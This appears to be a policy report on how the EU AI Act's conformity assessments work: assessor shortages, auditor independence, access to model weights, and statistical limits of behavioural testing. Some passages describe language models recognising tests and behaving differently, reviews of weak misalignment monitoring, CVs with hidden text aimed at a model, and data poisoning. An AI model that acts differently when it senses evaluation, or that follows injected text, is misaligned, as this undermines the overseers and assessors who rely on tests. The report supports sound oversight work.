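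Other countries were hardly further ahead. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act's implementation, considered the choice of national authorities clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. An assessor can't apply for designation until there is an authority to apply to. Team-NB expected designation procedures to begin in earnest only in early 2027.

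Very few organisations, and perhaps none, are likely to have a full designation under the AI Act in December 2026, though the evidence above doesn't give an exact number. The maker of the face-identification system should check that its assessor is on the Commission's list, with the right codes, before paying a deposit.

### What happened with medical devices

The EU gave assessors new duties and too little time when it adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017. Every notified body in the field had to apply for designation again. Applications opened in November 2017, but the first body did not receive its designation until January 2019. Only 20 had received designation when the rules took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic.

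Manufacturers meanwhile had to replace nearly 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules, about 17,000 of which were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The Commission's figures from January 2023 showed how badly this was going:

| Medical devices under the 2017 rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies designated by January 2023 | 36 |
| Applications from manufacturers by October 2022 | 8,120 |
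| Certificates issued by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| Certificates expected by May 2024 at that pace | About 7,000 |

Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Some manufacturers said they would withdraw older devices rather than wait for certification, and hospitals worried about losing products that had no substitute. In March 2023 the EU extended the May 2024 deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that manufacturers had applied in time.

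If AI designations started in January 2027 and went at the same pace, the first notified body would be ready in March 2028, three months after the rules for biometric systems begin. The twentieth would follow in July 2030. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that in October 2025 Team-NB warned the Commission about a shortage. After the 2026 deal, the association repeated that the extra year for products didn't make up for almost two years in which hardly anyone had prepared. It also expects assessments to take longer while harmonised standards are missing, since assessors will have to work out for themselves what counts as compliance.

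Team-NB represents companies that would like an easier designation, so it has a reason to be pessimistic. The comparison is also too pessimistic in some respects, because device assessors had to undergo joint inspections by the Commission and experts from several countries, a slow step that the AI Act doesn't include. An applicant that is already accredited, as DEKRA is, could complete the process in much less than fourteen months.

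The queue should also be shorter because the AI Act mostly exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, whereas device makers had to renew certificates for products they had sold for years. According to the recitals to the amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the rules start can keep selling that model without a certificate. The face-identification maker could sell one copy in November 2027 and thousands afterwards, although a system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This reduces the assessors' workload, but it also gives companies a reason to rush a system out before the deadline and then leave it unimproved.

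A new biometric system has no such option. If it needs a notified body and none has the right codes, its maker can't lawfully sell it. The market surveillance authority, rather than a notified body, assesses systems for the police, immigration and asylum authorities, but it will need the same scarce experts.

The European Commission has said it will issue guidelines on assessors' competence and on the designation procedure. The guidelines would help most if they came before the bulk of the applications. If they come late, governments will have to choose between approving assessors they aren't sure about and postponing the rules again. The history of medical devices suggests governments would postpone.

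### Paid by the companies they assess

More notified bodies would shorten the queue, but they would also compete for business from the providers whose systems they assess. A provider that finds one assessor too strict can take its next system to another. Even an honest assessor may therefore give a regular client the benefit of the doubt a little too often.

The standard warning about notified bodies is the fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast-implant maker that had approval for a medical-grade gel but used industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so employees had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

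Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't buying enough of the approved gel. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice found that notified bodies had no general duty to check such records or arrive unannounced. It also held that the device rules were meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from a negligent notified body. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. French courts issued conflicting rulings for years, until an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An assessor's liability for the same kind of failure can therefore depend on where the victim sues. Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but it doesn't settle when they have to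 pay damages.

The EU tightened the device rules after the scandal. In 2013 the Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and began joint inspections of the bodies themselves. The 2017 reform requires at least one unannounced audit of each manufacturer every five years, with tests on samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, and assessors' pay may not depend on the outcome of an assessment.

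The AI Act's own procedure for biometric systems contains none of these safeguards. It provides for periodic audits but doesn't require any to be unannounced. It has no rule on rotating auditors, and Article 31 doesn't cover pay. A notified body could adopt such rules as part of its duty to safeguard impartiality, and a good one probably would. But the rules against assessors getting too close to the companies they assess will still be stricter for an AI system inside an implant than for one that identifies people's faces. The only apparent reason for the difference is that there has already been a scandal over medical devices.

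Surprise checks would make sense for software too. After certification, a maker could substitute a smaller, cheaper model, the equivalent of industrial silicone. An auditor who obtained a customer's copy without warning could compare its digital fingerprint with the certified version's in minutes.

Changing who chooses and pays the auditor might do more. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had picked and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The measures were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown, and measuring pollution is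 simpler than assessing an AI system. Still, the effect is large enough to make the AI Act's arrangement look like a poor default. Under the variant for systems overseen by the AI Office, the provider already doesn't choose its assessor, though it still pays. Extending that variant to all biometric systems would be practical once there are enough notified bodies.

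## How much of a system may an assessor examine?

A notified body works mainly from what the provider gives it. It reads the documentation first and may examine the trained model only if all other means have failed to establish whether the system complies. Annex VII sets this order for biometric systems, and Article 43 applies the same rules on data, tests and models to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

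The CV tool's maker assesses it, so the first outsider to ask for access would be a market surveillance authority, which has different powers from a notified body.

### What the documentation reveals

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must explain the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The provider must also describe the training data and the computing resources used, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

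Annex IV also asks for a description of the "system architecture", which means the way the software components feed into one another, not the architecture of a model. The CV tool's provider could draw a diagram that shows the laboratory's model, with its billions of weights, as a single box. One component would extract the text of a CV for the model to score, another would apply the cut-off, and the last would show recruiters the ranking.

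The maker of the face-identification system trained its own network, so it can describe more. It presumably has to explain its choice of network as a key design choice. But Annex IV doesn't expressly require it to state how many layers the network has, how large they are or how they connect, so an assessor who wants these details may have to request them separately.

Some assessors will start with less documentation, because small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly above that size, may supply it in a simplified form that the Commission has to design. Under the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), notified bodies must accept this form.

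### From the data to the model

After the documentation, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it, if appropriate through a secure remote connection. This access can reveal problems that an accurate test report does not show. Suppose the face-identification maker reports that its system identified 92% of the faces in a test with 20,000 photographs. The notified body compares the data sets and finds that half of those photographs were also in the training data. The system identified 99% of the faces in that half, but only 85% in the other half. The signed test report was accurate, but 85% is the better estimate of how the system will do on new footage.

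The provider then carries out further tests, and if doubts remain, the notified body runs its own. The last step, under point 4.5 of Annex VII, is access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, including the weights. The notified body gets this access only if it needs the model to assess conformity and makes a reasoned request "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and have proved insufficient. Access is subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

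The European Commission's text of the annex leaves open whether "access" means a copy of the weights, a supervised session on the maker's computers, or just permission to run the model. It also doesn't specify who settles the dispute if a maker keeps proposing one more test as a "reasonable" alternative. The notified body's best answer is that it can't certify what it hasn't been able to verify. A strict assessor can therefore probably get to see the model if it insists, but the text also gives lenient assessors a legal reason never to ask.

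### What public authorities may demand

Market surveillance authorities have similar powers over documents and data. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can also obtain the source code, which Annex VII doesn't mention. But Article 74 doesn't mention the trained model.

| | Notified body (Annex VII) | Market surveillance authority (Article 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Receives it with the application | Full access where necessary |
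| Data sets | Full access where necessary | Full access where necessary |
| Source code | Not mentioned | On reasoned request, if necessary and if other checks are exhausted or insufficient |
| Trained model and weights | On reasoned request, if necessary and if other means are exhausted and insufficient | Not mentioned |

The authority's condition is slightly easier to meet than the notified body's, which requires other checks to be both exhausted and insufficient. For the authority, checks based on the provider's data and documentation need only be one or the other, so it needn't complete them all if it can already see that they won't be enough.

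Access to source code is a poor substitute for access to the trained model. In ordinary software the code determines what the program does, but in a neural network it mostly determines the architecture and how training proceeds, while the weights are stored in a separate file. An authority with only the code of the face-identification system could count the network's layers but couldn't use the system to identify faces.

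A market surveillance authority may have another way to get the weights. The EU's general law on market surveillance, which Article 74 leaves intact, lets authorities acquire samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. If the maker of the face-identification system sells copies that run on customers' computers, an authority could obtain a copy that includes the weights, though the maker may have encrypted them. The CV tool runs on remote servers, so there is no copy to obtain.

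The AI Office has a broader power over the systems it supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order the company to give access to the system and explain it, appoint outside experts to help, and fine the company if it refuses. The wording seems broad enough to include the model's weights, and it doesn't require the Office to try all other means first.

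### When the provider doesn't have the weights

The CV tool's provider sends each application to the laboratory's servers and gets a score back. The provider has never had the model's weights, so it can't show them to anyone. It therefore assesses its own product with less access to the model than a notified body could demand from the face-identification maker.

The amended Article 25 is meant to help companies in this position by requiring a supplier to make a written agreement with the provider on information and technical access. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described the change as extending cooperation duties to the makers of general-purpose models. The old text arguably covered them already, since it denied them the exemption for free and open-source tools, but the new text names AI models explicitly.

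A duty that appears stricter applies when someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one. For example, an employer that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants becomes the provider of that high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The maker has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

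Neither duty mentions weights. A laboratory could argue that it has given "technical access" by letting the CV firm run extra tests over the same connection its customers use. That would be enough to answer many of the firm's questions about age or career breaks. The European Commission's *Article 25* also protects trade secrets, but the clause refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, while the duty to make a written agreement is in paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting mistake, since paragraph 3 contains no duty to share anything. A laboratory's lawyers would in any case point to the recitals, which extend the protection to suppliers in general.

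Schnurr (2026) warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may stop serving high-risk providers. Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties, were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The warning is still plausible, because a laboratory with millions of customers would lose little by dropping a small CV firm.

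Schnurr also describes supply chains in which a written agreement with the right company is hard to get. A firm that reaches a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company, which may know little about how the model works. An agent may consult a website that the agent's provider has never heard of and whose owner doesn't know the site has become part of a high-risk system. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract templates, but these would help little with a supplier that nobody can identify in advance.

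The rules for general-purpose models require the laboratory to document its model's design choices and training data, as set out in the annex reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This documentation is for the AI Office and national authorities. Firms that build on the model receive a shorter description, which includes the model's architecture and size but not its weights.

If an authority can't finish investigating the CV tool because it lacks information about the laboratory's model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Only market surveillance authorities have this right. If the face-identification maker rebuilt its system on a rented model, its notified body could request the weights under Annex VII, but the maker couldn't supply them. The body couldn't turn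 to the AI Office, so it would have to rely on the contract between the maker and the laboratory, or refuse the certificate.

A provider can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model whose developer publishes the weights. The provider could then show the weights to any assessor, but it might still know little about the training data.

### How many checks need the model?

Most of the checks that researchers have proposed for the Act don't involve the model at all. Buscemi and colleagues divided the Act's obligations into eleven requirements, split these into 48 smaller ones, and matched them to 66 verification activities. They sorted the activities along two dimensions. The first is the type of activity, control or test. The second is the target, which can be the data, the model, the provider's processes, the final product, or several of these. Counting the entries in their tables gives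 this result:

| Activities | Controls | Tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 13 | 66 |
| Those that concern the model at least in part | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Those that concern only the model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only one activity concerns the model alone. It tests whether the model's confidence scores match how often it is right, and an assessor can do this using only the outputs. Outputs are also enough for comparing error rates between groups of people and for some methods of explaining individual results. Of the four tests, only saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, usually require access to the inside of the model. The model's architecture comes up in only one activity, which checks whether the provider has documented it.

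Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to a system under development at Scania, the Swedish truck maker. The system monitors data sent between a vehicle's components and raises an alarm if the traffic looks like a cyberattack. It combines machine learning with logical rules that engineers can read, and people must check all low-confidence detections. The developers tested it under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks. They also used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature of the traffic contributed to an alarm.

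The architecture entry for this system traces the data from capture through processing and detection to the alert. Annex IV uses "architecture" in the same sense, to mean a series of components that includes the trained model. This case is easier than most because the system has readable rules that an assessor can inspect, unlike the CV tool's rented model. It is weak evidence that the mapping catches faults, since several entries describe what the developers should do, and the paper doesn't compare the results with those of another method.

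Buscemi and colleagues drew their activities mainly from existing standards and audit manuals, which contain few methods for inspecting weights because few such methods are settled. The small number of model checks therefore doesn't prove that assessors rarely need the model.

### Should the model come last?

The argument for late access is that it protects trade secrets. A company may spend years and millions of euros on a model that fits in a file, and anyone who copies the file gets most of the benefit without the expense. Assessors have a duty of confidentiality, but a leak can't be undone, so it makes sense to avoid the risk when they can answer the question just as well with a test.

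The objection is that a notified body can't adequately check a provider using documents the provider wrote, because they contain only what the provider knew and chose to record. The notified body's own tests would help, but it may never see a reason to run them if a careless provider's file is well written. Point 4.5 makes this worse by requiring the notified body to give reasons for requesting access to the model. That is hard to do for a fault that has left no trace in the documents or the tests, even though such a fault would most justify examining the model.

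Some evidence suggests that fuller access changes assessors' conclusions, though it comes from voluntary reviews of an AI laboratory, not from conformity assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the report's claim that catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was unlikely. The three reviewers work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and read the internal version of the report.

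Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict by trusting the monitoring too much, which would matter once the models became more capable.

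This supports the case for fuller documents more than the case for access to weights. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal report, which Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Later reviewers, working on METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more information because they received the private report and extensive other data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reviewers for METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had some non-public material and judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very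 low. Neither review shows how much access mattered, because METR might have disagreed with Anthropic after reading only the public versions.

Trade secrets limited what METR could publish more than what it could see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, but at least someone other than the developer has seen the evidence.

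Notified bodies could work in a similar way. Concern about trade secrets justifies controlling how an assessor examines a model much more than it justifies delaying the examination. The maker could let the assessor examine the weights at the maker's premises, on a computer from which nobody can copy them, and the certificate need not reveal any details. The Commission can update Annex VII by delegated act in the light of technical progress, so it could allow supervised access from the start without waiting for a new law. Until assessors have reliable methods for interpreting weights, they would probably use that access mostly to run their own tests on the model and confirm that it is the version the maker sells.

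## What can tests of a system's behaviour establish?

Behavioural testing assesses a system by its outputs for chosen inputs, without looking inside. A good test can prove that a system has a fault and estimate how often it occurs. Proving that a fault is rare takes many more tests, and the result holds only for inputs like those tested.

### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The article doesn't prescribe metrics, and the Commission only has to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

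A declared figure means little without the conditions it applies to. Suppose the face-identification system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If a customer searches a database of 1,000 faces, about one search in 1,000 will produce a false match, but with 100,000 faces, about one in ten will.

To meet the robustness requirement, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also deal with feedback loops. For example, a CV tool that learned from recruiters' choices might partly learn from its own rankings, because recruiters mostly look at the applicants it put at the top. To meet the cybersecurity requirement, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its outputs, for instance by tampering with the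 training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a German research institute's checklist, includes documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions among the ways to demonstrate compliance. Providers can produce this evidence with four kinds of test:

| Test | CV tool | Face-identification system |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, which the developers kept out of training | Old applications that recruiters have already judged | Footage of people who don't appear in the training data |
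| Error rates for subgroups | Wrongful rejections by age | Missed matches by age, sex and skin colour |
| Perturbed inputs | The same CV with a new layout or graduation date | The same face in poor light or partly hidden |
| Adversarial testing | A CV with hidden text addressed to the language model | Glasses or make-up designed to cause a false match |

The results of adversarial tests have to be interpreted differently from those of other tests, because the tester is trying to make the system fail. If one attack in 200 works, an attacker can use that attack every time, so the system may fail far more often than the 0.5% measured in the test. Tampering with training data is especially hard to detect by testing, because the planted fault may appear only with an input that no tester would think of.

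### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose the CV tool's provider worries that the tool sometimes mixes up two applicants' work histories. The provider tests the tool on 3,000 applications and finds no mix-ups. The true rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

Let p be the proportion of applications on which the tool fails. If the firm picks n test cases independently and at random, each has a probability of 1 − p of passing, so the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm then looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

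(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, a test of n cases would come out clean less than 5% of the time, so the firm can treat 3 ÷ n as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 50,000 applications |
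|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The 3,000 clean tests are therefore compatible with 50 mix-ups a year. The firm would have to decide, as part of its risk management, whether that is acceptable. To lower the bound to 0.01%, it would need 30,000 clean tests, which is more than half the number of applications the tool handles in a year.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. With one mix-up in 3,000 tests, the firm could claim only that the rate is below 0.16%. After repairing the fault, the firm would need to test the tool on new cases. A clean result on the same 3,000 would be much weaker evidence, because the developers would have adjusted the tool to pass them.

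### Small groups need larger tests

In the earlier example, 4% of the CV tool's applications come from qualified people aged 50 or over, so a random sample of 3,000 contains about 120 of their applications. For this group, the bound is 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5%. All 50 mix-ups that the clean test cannot rule out could affect the 2,000 qualified older applicants who apply each year.

The problem is worse when the firm has to compare two groups. After its changes, the tool wrongly rejected 8% of qualified older applicants and 7% of qualified younger ones, a gap of 1 percentage point against a limit of 2. The 95% margin of error for such a gap is approximately:

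1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of qualified applicants tested. With the roughly 80 older and 320 younger qualified applicants in the firm's original test set, the margin would be 6.6 points. The older group's true rejection rate might be almost 8 points higher than the younger group's, or it might be lower. The tool's measured result would pass, but the test would be far too small to show that the tool met the limit.

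To reduce the margin of error to 1 point, the firm would need about 3,450 qualified older applicants and four times as many younger ones. With the tool's usual mix of applicants, that means testing 86,000 applications, or about 20 months' worth. A panel of recruiters would also have to decide which of those applicants were qualified. Few small firms will do this, so an assessor who sees a declared gap of 1 point should first ask for the margin of error.

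### Audits made through queries alone

An easier way to look for unequal treatment is to submit two versions of the same CV that differ in one detail and compare the results. Nobody has to decide who is qualified, and the tester needs only the access any customer has.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models from eight companies this way. They created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Each model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

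Only pairs with different answers count towards the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.4. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

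Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how companies train models after the initial training caused the reversal. Their audit can't confirm this, because it measured only outputs and included only one model from 2023. It does show that paired tests can be precise, with a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, though this took 48,048 queries.

A second audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found much less. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They put different names on otherwise identical applications and asked the models to rate an application from 1 to 5, accept or reject it, or rank four applicants. None of the 36 comparisons between groups that they planned in advance remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction was necessary because 36 comparisons at the usual 5%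 level produce almost two false alarms on average.

A test that finds no bias rules out only biases large enough for it to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran could detect a gap of about half a percentage point in hiring decisions. Their hiring rankings were initially too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions, the largest reported by an earlier study of charitable aid. After adding 3,000 rankings, they could rule out that penalty for Black applicants in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

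The researchers also checked their method by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Assessors could easily do the same check. If a test misses a fault that the assessor planted, a clean result from that test is only weak evidence that the system has no such fault.

Being listed first also raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of any name when measured on the same scale. The data aren't precise enough to confirm that order has the larger effect, so the paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. Still, an assessor who always listed the younger applicant first could mistake an effect of order for age discrimination.

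The two audits used different models, applications and instructions, so their results needn't conflict. Neither can show whether the CV firm's own tool is fair. An audit of the laboratory's model leaves out the firm's instructions to the model, the firm's cut-off score and the human review, all of which affect who reaches the shortlist. The firm has to run the test on the finished tool.

### Test cases that differ from real ones

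The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will process. Testers who use paired CVs deliberately depart from this assumption. *PopResume* (2026), which introduces a set of CVs for testing hiring software, objects that inserting demographic details by hand disrupts the natural relationship between those details and the rest of the CV.

A paired test, which changes one detail of an application and compares the tool's results, can miss a disadvantage to older applicants. If the firm changes only the graduation date, from 2012 to 1985, it creates an applicant with 27 unexplained years. A real older applicant has a longer career, earlier job titles and perhaps experience with software that no longer exists. The tool might ignore the date but still mark the applicant down for the old software. Error rates for real applicants would include that effect,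 but a paired test on dates would not. The firm therefore needs error rates to measure the whole disadvantage and paired tests to help find its cause.

Test cases must also be independent. Vohra and Ravikiran built their hiring tests from only twelve basic profiles, each with 40 pairs of names. They checked that leaving out any one profile hardly changed the main results, but a less careful tester could easily count variations of one profile as independent cases. Suppose the CV firm puts 250 names on each of twelve CVs and gets 3,000 clean results. If failures depend on the layout or career history rather than the name, the firm has tested only twelve independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 22% rather than 0.1%.

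Even a study designed to avoid such mistakes can contain one. When Vohra and Ravikiran tried a new wording of their instructions, applications with Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. Their schedule had put the White names on better applications, which had also scored 0.43 points higher under the original wording. The resulting gap looked like strong evidence that the new wording had caused discrimination. When they distributed the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

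### The same question with a different answer

Language models can give different answers to the same input. A CV might score 61 on Monday and 65 on Tuesday, so with a cut-off of 64 the applicant would be rejected the first day and shortlisted the second. The firm won't notice this if it tests each CV only once.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how much a single try at a question can miss. They wrote 136 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each task has four versions, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, making 544 questions. They put each question to each of 18 models six times.

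The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that the same five models would get all four versions of a task right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row, an average of 85.8% of the time.

If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right in only 61% of cases (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

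An assessor has to vary the tests as well as repeat them. Repeating a test reveals unstable answers, but it won't reveal that a model always fails a different version of the task. In one task about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three versions for 11 in total.

Test results also depend on the system's settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistency score, 92.4%, at very high reasoning effort. At low effort, its single-try accuracy fell by only 3 points, to 94.9%, but its consistency score fell to 74.3%. If a provider tested its product at high effort and then sold it at low effort to save money, the declared accuracy would be almost right, but the product would be far less dependable than the version tested.

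These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, fewer than the best models did, but each had only one try, so nobody knows how consistent people would have been.

A sensible test of the CV tool would be to score each CV several times and report how often the shortlist decision changes. It would be strange for a provider to object that Article 15 requires consistency over the system's lifecycle but not between runs, since a system that could reject an applicant by chance is hardly consistent. Turning off the model's built-in randomness helps, but Vohra and Ravikiran caution that it doesn't guarantee identical answers.

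### Systems that recognise a test

A test also assumes that the system behaves as it would in normal use. This was once a safe assumption for software, apart from deliberate cheating, but language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that newer Claude models attempted fewer unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations than Mythos 5 did. The newer models also recognised the tests more often, so the researchers couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

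Hiring audits can be just as easy for models to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what each was for. When a request contained four identical applications under different names, the models described it as a bias test 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure fell to 2%, and for single applications it was zero. Submitting CVs one at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, is therefore safer than submitting them side by side.

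It is harder to show that recognition changes the result. The models gave all four identical applications the same rank every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They may therefore have been treating equal applicants equally rather than hiding a preference. Recognition is also difficult to measure. When the question offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, the models chose it for 74% of the requests that varied in quality and contained no comparison between demographic groups.

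A provider can also prepare its system for a test it knows in advance. Assessors should therefore keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions for a similar reason.

### The case for testing behaviour

Despite these problems, behavioural tests should remain the core of an assessment, because they measure what affects people, such as whether an applicant gets an interview, regardless of the tool's internal workings. A test of the finished tool also covers the parts around the model, such as the software that extracts text from CVs. If that software drops the second column of a page, qualified applicants will miss the shortlist even if the model's weights are good.

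The same test works for any technology. Punzi and colleagues describe CV-screening tools that count matching keywords, tools that convert text into numbers and measure similarity, and tools that use a language model to produce a score. An assessor would need different skills to examine the inside of each, but could send the same 3,000 CVs to all of them and compare the error rates. If the CV firm replaced its model, it could rerun the same tests to see whether older applicants fared worse.

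Testing also avoids most disputes over trade secrets. Gao and colleagues audited models from eight companies through commercial services, without needing their weights or training data. An authority could test the CV tool the same way, even while the laboratory was disputing the meaning of "technical access".

A failure found by testing is also hard to dispute. If the tool consistently rejects a CV with one graduation date and accepts the same CV with another, the provider can repeat the test and see the same result. People can then agree that the model has a fault even if they disagree about how it works.

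A test that finds no fault is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. A fault that appears once in a million cases, or only with one unusual phrase, can go undetected in all the tests a provider could afford to run. This is one reason researchers have compared auditors who can examine a model's weights with auditors who can only send it queries.

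## Can a model's architecture and weights be audited?

An assessor can establish some facts about an AI system from its architecture alone and can prove others mathematically if the model is small. Inspecting the weights of a large language model is still at the research stage. It sometimes reveals faults that tests miss, but researchers haven't agreed on how to do it or what should count as a pass.

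### Architecture, weights and the surrounding system

A model's architecture specifies its components, their sizes and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers that training sets within this structure. The model usually runs inside a larger system, which may include retrieval (software that looks up documents and adds them to the model's input), a memory of earlier cases, and tools such as web search.

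The architecture alone reveals little about how a system treats people. Suppose a very simple CV tool rates each applicant's skills from 0 to 10 and calculates:

score = w₁ × skills + w₂ × years since graduation

Anna has a skill rating of 8 and graduated 30 years ago. Ben has a rating of 6 and graduated 5 years ago.

| Weights | Anna's score | Ben's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 10, w₂ = 1 | 110 | 65 | Anna |
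| w₁ = 10, w₂ = −1 | 50 | 55 | Ben |

Both versions have the same architecture, so an assessor who saw only the formula couldn't tell which one the provider sells. The version with the negative weight subtracts a point for every year since graduation and puts the less skilled applicant first. Anyone can see this in a file with two weights, but in a model with billions of them, a single weight rarely has such a plain meaning.

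The weights don't fully determine the system's output either. Suppose the real CV tool retrieves the CVs of an employer's ten most recent hires and has the model compare each applicant with them. An employer that has hired only people under 35 might then get a different ranking from one with older staff, even though both use the same model.

### What the architecture settles

Some statements about a system are true whatever its weights are, and an assessor can check them without running a single test.

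An input can affect the score only if a path through the system connects them. If the provider deletes the years since graduation from the formula, no choice of w₁ can make the score depend on them directly, though the skill rating might still favour younger applicants, for example by rewarding knowledge of new software. Checking for such paths rules out very little in the real CV tool, because the language model reads the whole CV and every word can influence the score. The check rules out much more in a tool that calculates the score from a short list of approved facts.

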